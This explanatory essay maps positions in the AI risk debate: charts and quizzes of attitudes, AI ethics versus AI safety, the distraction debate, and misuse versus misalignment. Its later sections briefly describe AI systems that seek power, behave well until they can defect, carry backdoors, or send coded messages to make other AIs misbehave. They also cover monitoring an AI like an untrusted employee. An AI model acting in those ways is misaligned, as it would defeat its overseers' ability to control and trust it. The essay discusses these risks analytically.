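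*The Three Battlelines for AI Safety*, an essay in the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily, has time horizon on one axis and risk appetite on the other. Risk appetite can distinguish people who make the same risk estimates. The invented siblings Vera and Paul agree on every prediction, but Paul would accept more risk of extinction to get medicines sooner, so he has the larger appetite. But appetite is hard to infer from what people ask for. Carl, the investor who thinks extinction almost impossible, may seem to have a large appetite only because he sees little risk.

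Brendan McCord, an entrepreneur who sold two AI start-ups and then founded a nonprofit for philosophy and technology, drew two maps for Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*. The first sizes each school of thought by money. It shows pessimism, which includes rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism, at $883 million over ten years, a figure McCord later raised to about $1.5 billion. He calls pessimism the "intellectual incumbent". Investors had put far more than that into companies building AI, however, and counting their spending as support for acceleration would reverse the ranking.

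McCord's second map is a quadrant map with optimistic movements at the top and pessimistic ones at the bottom. He puts many existing movements on the left because they are "means-oriented". The right side, by implication, is for people who ask what ends technology should serve. His own institute would presumably go near the top right, with few other movements nearby.

The movements on the left probably don't ignore ends. McCord himself writes that accelerationists treat growth and technological progress as the sole ends of human life, and that effective altruists start from the premise that distance in space or time shouldn't affect how much we help someone, which is a claim about what matters. He complains that both take their ends for granted instead of debating them. That may be fair, but it makes the horizontal axis a measure of how philosophical a movement is, as judged by a philosopher's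 institute. The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won’t Save Us From AI* objects that no such project can be neutral, because any principled account of benefits and harms depends on a substantial idea of the human good that not everyone will share.

A commenter at Cosmos Institute objected to treating the two poles as equals. The commenter thought the existential risk movement, for all its flaws, was trying to find the truth, while e/acc openly advocated "unrestricted memetic warfare". A quadrant map can't reflect this objection because it shows where people stand but not how good their arguments are.

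Some compasses have corners but no axes. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a forum post written after Forbes revealed in late 2023 that the physicist Guillaume Verdon had founded e/acc, describes one in words:

- Bottom left: people who want a pause or more red tape, including those protecting jobs and, in the post's hostile wording, "woke ethics grifters".
- Top left: effective altruists who want one benevolent AI in charge, and state agencies that make use of them.
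- Top right: e/acc, which the post describes as often aligned with American corporations and the military industry.
- Bottom right: supporters of d/acc, a philosophy that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had just proposed. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

The camps on the left seem to want AI restrained, and those on the right seem to want it built. The vertical axis may show how concentrated power should be, but the post doesn't name it, and it puts a question mark after each right-hand corner. Without named axes, a quadrant map is just a list of four camps. The post also names eleven people it leaves off the map, including LeCun, Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis, Tegmark and Marcus. One reader asked which quadrant covers wanting AI to build habitats in the asteroid belt for anyone tired of Earth's politics.

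Buterin's argument for d/acc gives a reason to measure attitudes to concentrated power separately. He ran nine polls on Twitter asking whether people would rather see AI monopolized by a single entity with a decade's head start or delayed by a decade for everyone. The majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small and the respondents chose themselves, so the percentages are a poor guide to wider public opinion. But they suggest that some people who favor delay fear a monopoly more than a rogue machine, and a chart with speed as its only policy axis would group them with the doomers.

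### Charts that place their users

The mapmaker decides where other people go on the charts so far, but a quiz lets people place themselves, at least in principle. *The AI Compass* (Willison, 2026) describes a quiz by the developer bambamramfan that asks 29 questions and assigns each user one of 30 archetypes. One axis runs from bad to good and the other from overhyped to transformative. Doomers and accelerationists both belong on the transformative side, at opposite ends of the other axis, so this chart supplies the label that the horseshoe lacked. It also has a place for the people Slow Boring described, who dismiss the danger because they think the technology is overrated.

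Each archetype has a real person as its "patron saint". Simon Willison, a software developer and the patron saint of The Garage Tinkerer, took the quiz and got that archetype. Random assignment would produce this match one time in thirty, so it is mild evidence that the quiz works, at least for people whose opinions its author already knew.

Other users had mixed reactions. FlowingData, a data visualization blog, reported a result near the middle: The Org Chart Survivor, an employee who has become the company's "AI Lead" on top of a normal job. Its author thought this "seems about right". In *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026), the Disassociated blogger came out as The True Believer, whose patron saint is the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell, and wasn't sure the label fitted. Doug Belshaw got the same label and rejected it in *I wouldn't call myself a 'true believer'*.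 He thinks AI is useful and lets most people do things they couldn't do before, but he also wants better regulation and worries about surveillance, especially with the far right on the rise. The quiz may well have put him at the right point, but "believer" suggests someone who would oppose restrictions, and neither axis measures that.

Critics also asked how the author had decided where each archetype goes. The author could have surveyed thousands of people and plotted their answers, or imagined how a famous person would answer and drawn a region around the result. The second method would record only the author's opinion of that person. Matthew Yglesias, who founded Slow Boring, is the patron saint of The B2B SaaS Consultant, the archetype for people who expect AI to raise productivity by a single-digit percentage, but one user thought he expected far more than that. FlowingData suspected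 that AI had produced both the quiz and its classifications.

A later version has only 15 questions, according to Imperfect's *graham-pilled toward ai*, whose author was classified as The Venture Capitalist. That isn't many for telling thirty archetypes apart, and a venture capitalist and a garage tinkerer may differ more in how they spend their days than in what they believe about AI.

Imperfect's *ai compass tests* describes two other quizzes. Keaton's AI Future Compass has 20 questions and had drawn almost 600 anonymous responses. One axis is whether AI will be existentially beneficial or dangerous, and the other is whether human institutions will handle it safely. The axes overlap, since many people think AI is dangerous because they expect institutions to fail. The *AI Safety Compass* has 40 questions. One axis runs from skepticism about AI risks to prioritizing safety research, and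 the other runs from closed source (restricted access to AI) to open source.

The *Singularity Possibilities Map* uses branching questions instead of axes. Users answer about 20 questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power, and arrive at one of 28 futures, from shared abundance to the collapse of civilization. Unlike on a chart, someone who expects AI to stop improving soon can go straight to a future in which it does, without a guess about superintelligence affecting the result. But the map sorts people only by what they expect, so someone who dreads a future and someone working to bring it about can reach the same ending.

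### The limits of two axes

| Chart | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| *The Three Battlelines for AI Safety* | Time horizon | Risk appetite |
| McCord's quadrant map | Pessimism to optimism | Means to ends |
| The AI Compass | Bad to good | Overhyped to transformative |
| AI Future Compass | Beneficial to dangerous | Institutions will or won't handle AI safely |
| *AI Safety Compass* | Skeptical of AI risks to giving safety research priority | Closed to open source |

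Three of the five charts have an axis that runs roughly from hope to fear, and each pairs it with a different second axis. In April 2023 the researcher Emma Bluemke posted a chart of many axes on which views about AI vary. Bristow and colleagues adapted it for their paper arguing against a two-sided picture of the debate. They also list nine disputes, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether open-source models will pose a significant risk. Pairing these nine questions would produce 36 quadrant maps, each grouping some people differently. Bristow and colleagues knew of no attempt to map the whole space of views.

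Adding a third axis may not separate people who disagree about policy. In *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, Isabel Dahlgren proposes five questions that a person could answer at a cocktail party, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The first three, which she would use for a three-dimensional plot, are when transformative AI will arrive, how likely it is to disempower humanity gradually before 2050 if governments add no further regulation, and whether the main threat is bad actors or AI systems themselves. All three answers are predictions, so Vera and Paul could give identical ones and occupy the same point, although she wants a pause and he opposes one. Dahlgren's fourth question, on how heavily governments should regulate AI, would separate them, and her fifth is about open-sourcing models. She accepts that any such plot is a simplification.

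Two axes can also be so closely related that the second adds little information. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, and each question splits them evenly. If the answers are unrelated, each quadrant holds about 25 people. If nine people in ten give matching answers to both questions, two quadrants hold 45 people each and the other two hold 5 each. The chart still shows four squares of equal size, so a reader may think all four positions are about equally popular.

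The AI Safety Compass probably has this problem to some extent. People who fear misaligned AI often want to restrict access to powerful models, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. People who think this fear is exaggerated often want models to be open. The forum post on e/acc quotes a group of "AI optimists" who think AI has turned out easier to control than many feared and who support open-source development. The quadrants with fewer people would include an official who doesn't fear rogue AI but wants to keep American models out of China, and a safety researcher who wants open models so that outsiders can study them. Even if there are few such people, they are a good reason to keep the second axis, because on a single line they would be grouped with one of the larger camps.

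The middle of a chart is the hardest part to read because people with very different views can end up there. Suppose a quiz scores four answers from −2 (strongly bad) to +2 (strongly good) and averages them. Someone who thinks AI is mildly useful and mildly harmful answers 0 four times and scores 0. Someone certain that AI will cure diseases and improve schools, but also destroy jobs and strengthen dictators, answers +2, +2, −2 and −2 and also scores 0. A third person, who has never thought about AI, picks the middle option each time and gets the same score. A politician seeking support for a moderate bill could work with the first person, would have to bargain hard with the second, and might not be able to interest the third.

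Boing Boing's *The AI compass tells you what flavor Basilisk food you are* gives an example of indifference and doubt appearing next to each other. The writer's result was on the border between The Shrug and The Skeptic, close to Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's angriest critics. A quiz could distinguish moderate people from torn ones by reporting how widely a person's answers vary as well as their average. To identify indifferent people, it would need to offer "I don't know" or "I don't care" as an answer. One person who took The AI Compass complained that its answers left no room for indifference, although one of its thirty archetypes is The Shrug.

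## Present harms and future catastrophe

People usually distinguish AI ethics from AI safety along an axis that runs from harms AI does today to a catastrophe it might cause later. Long used a similar axis to separate his realists from his doomers. Häggström would drop the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because forecasts have shortened. Other critics think the axis was always faulty because it combines several questions and gives two overlapping groups a reason to fight.

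### What "near-term" and "long-term" combine

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), which predates the labels of 2023, compared researchers' definitions of near-term and long-term issues and found them inconsistent, sometimes within a single document. For example, a 2017 guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Disinformation, which exists now and could get much worse with better AI, fits both definitions.

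They proposed four dimensions instead, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether research concerns today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns effects on society now or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether it concerns effects that people already understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it covers effects of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

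Standard near-term topics include bias in software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, while standard long-term topics include loss of control over an AI system far more capable than people.

| Dimension | Biased decision software | Loss of control over superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate, and perhaps lasting for generations | Permanent, starting in a few years or many decades |
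| Certainty | High for the unfair decisions, low for their effects decades later | Low |
| Extremity | Small for each decision, possibly very large in total | As large as any effect could be |

The old terms fit the first row but mislead in the second. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could worsen inequality irreversibly. Suppose software wrongly refuses a couple a mortgage, so their children inherit less. A later system then scores the children as bad risks because they own so little. Someone who studies that chain studies both present technology and its effects forty years from now. "Long-term" fits the other topic only if superhuman AI is far away. The fictional Vera, who expects AI to outdo experts in 3 years, would expect the "long-term" problem to arrive before those children finish school.

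Separating capabilities from impacts also makes room for work on the lasting effects of current AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone charted research groups along these two dimensions. They put the AI Now Institute, a critic of AI already in use, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They put most of their own work in the corner for current or fairly near systems with lasting effects, which they thought other researchers had neglected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) fits there too, since it suggests ways in which existing AI could add to the danger from other sources of existential risk. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay against making extinction by AI a priority, argues that AI built into an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions, and that a flawed, rather stupid AI is more likely to do so than a superintelligent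 one.

People choose their topics partly by how certain and how extreme the problems are. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no way to work productively on either. The foundation Open Philanthropy, other things being equal, preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division comes from whether people prioritize certain problems or extreme ones. Moral views also matter, such as the belief that we should help the worst off first.

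The two-camp picture also leads people to answer arguments that their opponents never made. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and could achieve anything yet, which a survey about dates couldn't settle.

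They admit that the four dimensions overlap, because the most extreme effects tend to be the most speculative. A topic's position also depends on the forecasts of the person who places it, and many safety researchers would object to the word "low" in the table's last column.

Experts' main worries are also spread across many risks rather than split between two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous AI capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists. The results don't show how many of these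 experts fear harms after 2030.

### Two stereotypes and what survives of them

Prunkl and Whittlestone sorted research topics, while Bristow and colleagues wrote about the researchers. In the September 2024 revision of their paper, they describe two stereotypes and then challenge them. The stereotypical ethics researcher believes that AI's present harms have social causes and that the excitement about recent AI is hype. The stereotypical safety researcher treats the risk of extinction as the technical problem of putting complex human aims into code, and thinks the excitement is justified.

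They object to "safety" as a name for work on extinction alone, and they find fault with the other names too. "Near term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can make people who prioritize them sound short-sighted. "Long term" can sound self-congratulatory. "Ethics" often reduces a branch of philosophy to a list of software faults. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism for an unfair decision about someone's job or criminal record. Because the discussion needs some names, they capitalize Ethics and Alignment to mark them as stereotypes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from definitions and reaches a similar view, arguing that the best account of the field draws no sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others.

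Bristow and colleagues still see two differences between the communities, besides their disagreements over probability and values. The communities grew out of separate disciplines with their own habits, and have often had little to do with each other. They also disagree about how much control developers have. Ethics researchers hold that the people who build AI can largely determine its effects and should answer for them, while safety researchers put more weight on competition between companies and countries. This second disagreement affects policy, because people who think a company could choose otherwise will blame the company, while those who think a rival would take its place will ask for a treaty.

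The two groups agree mostly on politics. Both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Both also fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

Bristow and colleagues advise people to keep the stereotypes from becoming true by acting as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. An ethics researcher might acknowledge that some recent progress in AI is real, or a safety researcher might criticize colleagues who dismiss algorithmic harms. Readers can't attribute such a statement to loyalty. It also helps people who hold the same view but keep quiet because they think they are alone. The advice works best while members of the speaker's group still respect the speaker, since the group can easily dismiss a frequent dissenter as a defector.

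Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of co-authorships linked people within one community. Some of that comes from the method, which labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever they believe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both lists. One stray keyword is enough to put an author in this mixed group, but the figure still suggests that the stereotypes leave out a large group in the middle.

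### Bender's objection to "schism"

In July 2023 Emily Bender published an essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", rejecting the idea that a once-united group had split. Bristow and colleagues also cite the essay for the harsher charges that concern about extinction has its roots in eugenics, contains nothing of value, and appeals to elites because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". If Bender is right, a call to meet in the middle isn't neutral, because people who have documented real harms would have to share their platform with people who have a frightening story, which would make that story more credible.

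Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject bridging, but believe that these critics are probably a minority and that many ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers made reasonable concessions. One concession would be to admit that talk of extinction helps technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors, and lets them ask for rules about future machines while avoiding rules about present ones.

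Their better reply to Bender, whom a head count doesn't answer, is that good ideas can be mixed with bad ones. They borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice in general, and a conception, which is one particular account of it. Someone could reject the version of AI safety that gives superhuman AI a grand role in human history and still want AI to be safe. This is a good answer to the charge about eugenics, since a warning can be correct even if the people who first gave it held repugnant views.

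Bridging the two concerns doesn't answer the charge that evidence for future catastrophe is missing. Whether bridging is wise depends on whether the danger is real. Presenting the concerns as equals misleads the public if AI can't escape human control in the foreseeable future, but refusing to discuss the danger is reckless if there is a one in ten chance that it will. Bridging suits people who are unsure about the danger, and Bender is not one of them.

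Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. He says that the safety researchers he speaks to almost never resent the actual work of ethics researchers. He is mostly on the safety side himself, so he may notice his opponents' complaints more. Ethics researchers may also complain more because they believe they are losing money and influence. Bristow and colleagues report that they do believe this, and note that some on the safety side dispute it.

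### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Much of the quarrel is about whether talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it.

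But attention to one subject can also increase attention to a related one. Häggström points out that if warnings about extinction make people think harder about AI's effects in general, total attention grows, and ethics may end up with more than before. Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* asks, in economists' terms, whether two worries are substitutes or complements. It notes that people rarely tell sports fans to worry about climate change instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, each of which can fail. For example, if the argument is that talk of extinction attracts investment, a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

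Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

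The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised the rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
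| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42, the only result in the table that supports the claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger June study found a small rise instead. The experiments therefore make a large effect on individuals unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one.

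People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe. They also expected the two to have roughly equal impact if they happened, which is strange if catastrophe could mean human extinction, so the ratings are probably rough impressions. Separate scales also let a person worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose.

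An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes, supports the same conclusion. People who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more in favor of tackling problems in AI ethics.

Governments and donors may not behave like survey participants. Häggström also cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald of what happened to AI ethics after extinction risk became news that spring. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The main evidence that attention had shifted away from AI ethics was Britain's AI Safety Summit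 that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

These figures rule out a collapse in support for AI ethics, but they can't show what would have happened without the extinction debate. ChatGPT had just made every question about AI more prominent, so ethics groups could have gained money and still received less than they otherwise would have. Grunewald tried to account for this by estimating how searches about extinction affected searches about other topics, while controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were close to zero, but the effect was clearly negative for copyright and clearly positive for the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates are valid only if no hidden cause drives both kinds of search.

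Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, has withdrawn the distraction argument. In a response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind over a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and didn't think events had supported either claim. Since the executive order, he wrote, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

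The same essay argues that the damage goes in the opposite direction, because hostility in Washington to "ethics" concerns has spread to the word "safety". Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover this reverse effect. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts their result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

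### Setting priorities without denying either risk

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, concentrates on present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out its position, which takes short-term, medium-term and long-term risks seriously but rejects superhuman AI as the sole focus of policy.

Loi and colleagues mainly criticize a way of ranking risks that they associate with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future and that some action has a 1% chance of preventing human extinction. The expected gain is 10 billion lives, more than the world's present population. By this measure, no hospital or anti-discrimination law could do as much good, and the conclusion hardly changes if the chance is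 much smaller. Loi and colleagues think that work on near and distant risks could be compatible, but that this calculation always puts the distant risks first.

They also object that its probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, so the odds aren't known as they are for a coin toss. They add that the method may favor dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weak democracy could fail to cooperate with others, which could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this chain about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but they see longtermists taking far less interest in it. The chain belongs in the region that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected, where current systems have lasting effects.

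The criticism of longtermism is strong, but many people who fear extinction can make their case without it. If the risk is 10% within the lifetime of most people now living, the expected loss is about 800 million people alive today. AlgorithmWatch could reply that the 10% is a guess. But any figure low enough to rank extinction below today's harms is also a guess, so the disagreement is then about probability rather than how to weigh the harms.

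Loi and colleagues also repeat the claim that speculation about disasters diverts attention and resources from concrete harms. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, itself a fair concern, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. A donor who lost interest in extinction risk from AI might have funded pandemic prevention instead.

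AlgorithmWatch's work includes tools for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, investigations of data centers and of the people who train AI, and a study of chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland. That study found that safeguards against election misinformation failed to protect regional candidates. An organization can choose such work because it is good at it and few others do it, and neither reason requires it to think the risk of extinction is low. Near the end of their paper, though, Loi and colleagues write that what is at stake is "not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence". This claim is hard to reconcile with taking long-term risks seriously, and their priorities don't depend on it.

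## Misuse and misalignment

People who worry more about an AI catastrophe than about present harms disagree about what would cause it. Some mainly fear misuse, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with an AI system's help, and others mainly fear misalignment in the system itself. The word "doomer" is used for both groups, and a single estimate of the risk doesn't show which cause a person fears.

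Suppose Vera and a colleague, Noor, both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Vera attributes 9 percentage points of it to misalignment and 1 to misuse, and Noor does the reverse. Their government proposes to merge the leading AI companies into one secret national project and race ahead of its rivals. Both women think the secrecy would halve the risk of misuse and the haste would raise the risk of misalignment by a third. The total risk would then rise to 12.5% on Vera's estimates and fall to just under 6% on Noor's. They would vote on opposite sides even though they agree on the current total risk and on how the project would change each kind of risk.

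### From accidents to misalignment

In 2019, AI policy analysts usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, for example by spreading deepfakes to disrupt politics. Accidents were harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes.

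They thought this pair left out a great deal because it directs attention to the last step before the harm. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

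Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situations people act in. A risk is structural if it would remain even if any one person behaved differently. For example, if AI made it easier to find hidden missile submarines, a country might doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. A war could start that way even if nobody misused AI and every system worked as designed.

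The word "accident" was also a poor fit for the extinction camp. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects that it suggests something unforeseen or free of negligence, and so would hardly fit a company that built a dangerous system after years of warnings. Some readers replied that the word need only mean a result nobody deliberately chose. The post's main objection, though, is that people use "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered everything.

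*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI as capable as people. Dafoe, by then at the company, was one of its many authors. The plan keeps the categories of misuse and structural risks but divides accidents by whether the AI system knew it was causing harm.

| Area | What happens | Main source of the risk |
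|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complicated |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from several people, organizations or AI systems interacting, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

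"Knowingly" is broad here and includes a system that has picked up an instinctive bias or learned in training to believe a harmful act is good. The vocabulary hadn't quite settled either, since Google DeepMind (2025) called the third area "accidents" when it announced the paper.

The remedies differ by area. Shah and colleagues want to counter hostile users by guarding the model from theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use and giving only vetted people access to its dangerous abilities. They want to counter a hostile AI with better supervision during training and, in case that fails, the precautions a company would take against an employee it doesn't trust. Their plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks. They argue that ordinary testing should deal with most mistakes, while structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for a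 developer to supply.

That is a reasonable division of labor for one company, but it reduces the four areas to two again. *Alignment is not all you need* lists problems that such a pair omits: races that push even careful developers into unsafe decisions, permanent dominance by whoever gets advanced AI first, and an economy in which people have no leverage because AI produces all the wealth.

### When one remedy feeds the other risk

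How much someone fears misalignment depends partly on whether they expect a system with the wrong goals to seek power. The usual argument for expecting this is that power helps with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend this argument against Sharadin in *Misalignment or misuse?*. Sharadin objects that a moderate amount of power often serves a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to overthrow humanity has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, for which more resources are always useful. Readers who side with Sharadin have less reason to fear misalignment, and may worry more about people misusing AI that obeys them.

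Success at alignment, in the narrow sense of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, also makes the worst kinds of misuse possible, because nobody can use a system to found a dictatorship unless it reliably does what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as a tradeoff whose size depends on circumstances. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some methods would not. They therefore put much weight on good governance and on methods that limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned.

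The two fears also lead to different plans for governments. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four paths on how much of each danger they involve. They use "lock-in" to mean a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
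| US national project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries slow each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Three of the four paths are rated low on misuse. Noor, who mostly fears misuse, would gain little from choosing the halt and would have to accept its drawbacks, which include slower benefits and being very hard to set up. Vera looks at the loss-of-control column, where only the halt is rated low. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favor the halt, so other people might rate it lower, for instance if they expected secret projects to continue. But even Barnett and Scher's ratings make the national project look good to someone worried about misuse and terrible to someone worried about loss of control.

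### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer choose who uses the model, monitor their requests or stop them from removing the model's refusals, so most of Google DeepMind's defenses against misuse no longer work.

People who fear that terrorists will misuse AI usually want model weights kept secret. Barnett and Scher say that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. They doubt that the kind of defensive investment Buterin proposed could offset this danger, because some of these weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

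In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) considered the same weapons but reached a different conclusion. He pointed out that militaries have probably built most of the worst ones. A government with a weapons program will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so keeping models secret may mostly hold back the people working on defenses. Someone who fears misuse by states might therefore want more open models.

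Specialists disagree on which of these misusers to fear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners. Of those who answered its questions on biological weapons, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that such weapons will be developed, or will do so within two to three years. They disagreed over whether the main threat was small groups or state programs with the means to produce weapons at scale. Knowing that someone fears misuse is not enough to predict their view on open weights.

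For someone who fears misalignment, whether to publish a model's weights may be a secondary issue. If a company trains a system that nobody can control, keeping its weights secret doesn't make it controllable, and the better policy is not to train it. Publishing a weaker model lets outsiders study it, but nobody can recall it afterward. A person could consistently support publishing today's models and want a worldwide ban on training much stronger ones.

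Concentrated power, which one of Long's readers wanted as a separate axis, is another reason to oppose secrecy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. These measures fall well short of publishing weights for everyone, but they conflict with the single national project that Noor supports as protection against misuse.

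### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Ngo offered the weapons example in arguing for abandoning the distinction. He had noticed that speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were, but all included misuse and misalignment. He doubts the pair because AI is changing from a tool into an agent. Misusing an agent will mean telling it to go and do something harmful, and from then on its behavior may look much the same as that of an agent that chose the harmful goal itself.

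He also argued that much of the technical work is the same for misuse and misalignment. Developers need much of the same machinery to monitor users as to monitor AI. Detecting a system that behaves well until it sees a chance to change course resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. One AI system sending another a coded message that makes it misbehave resembles a person finding a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

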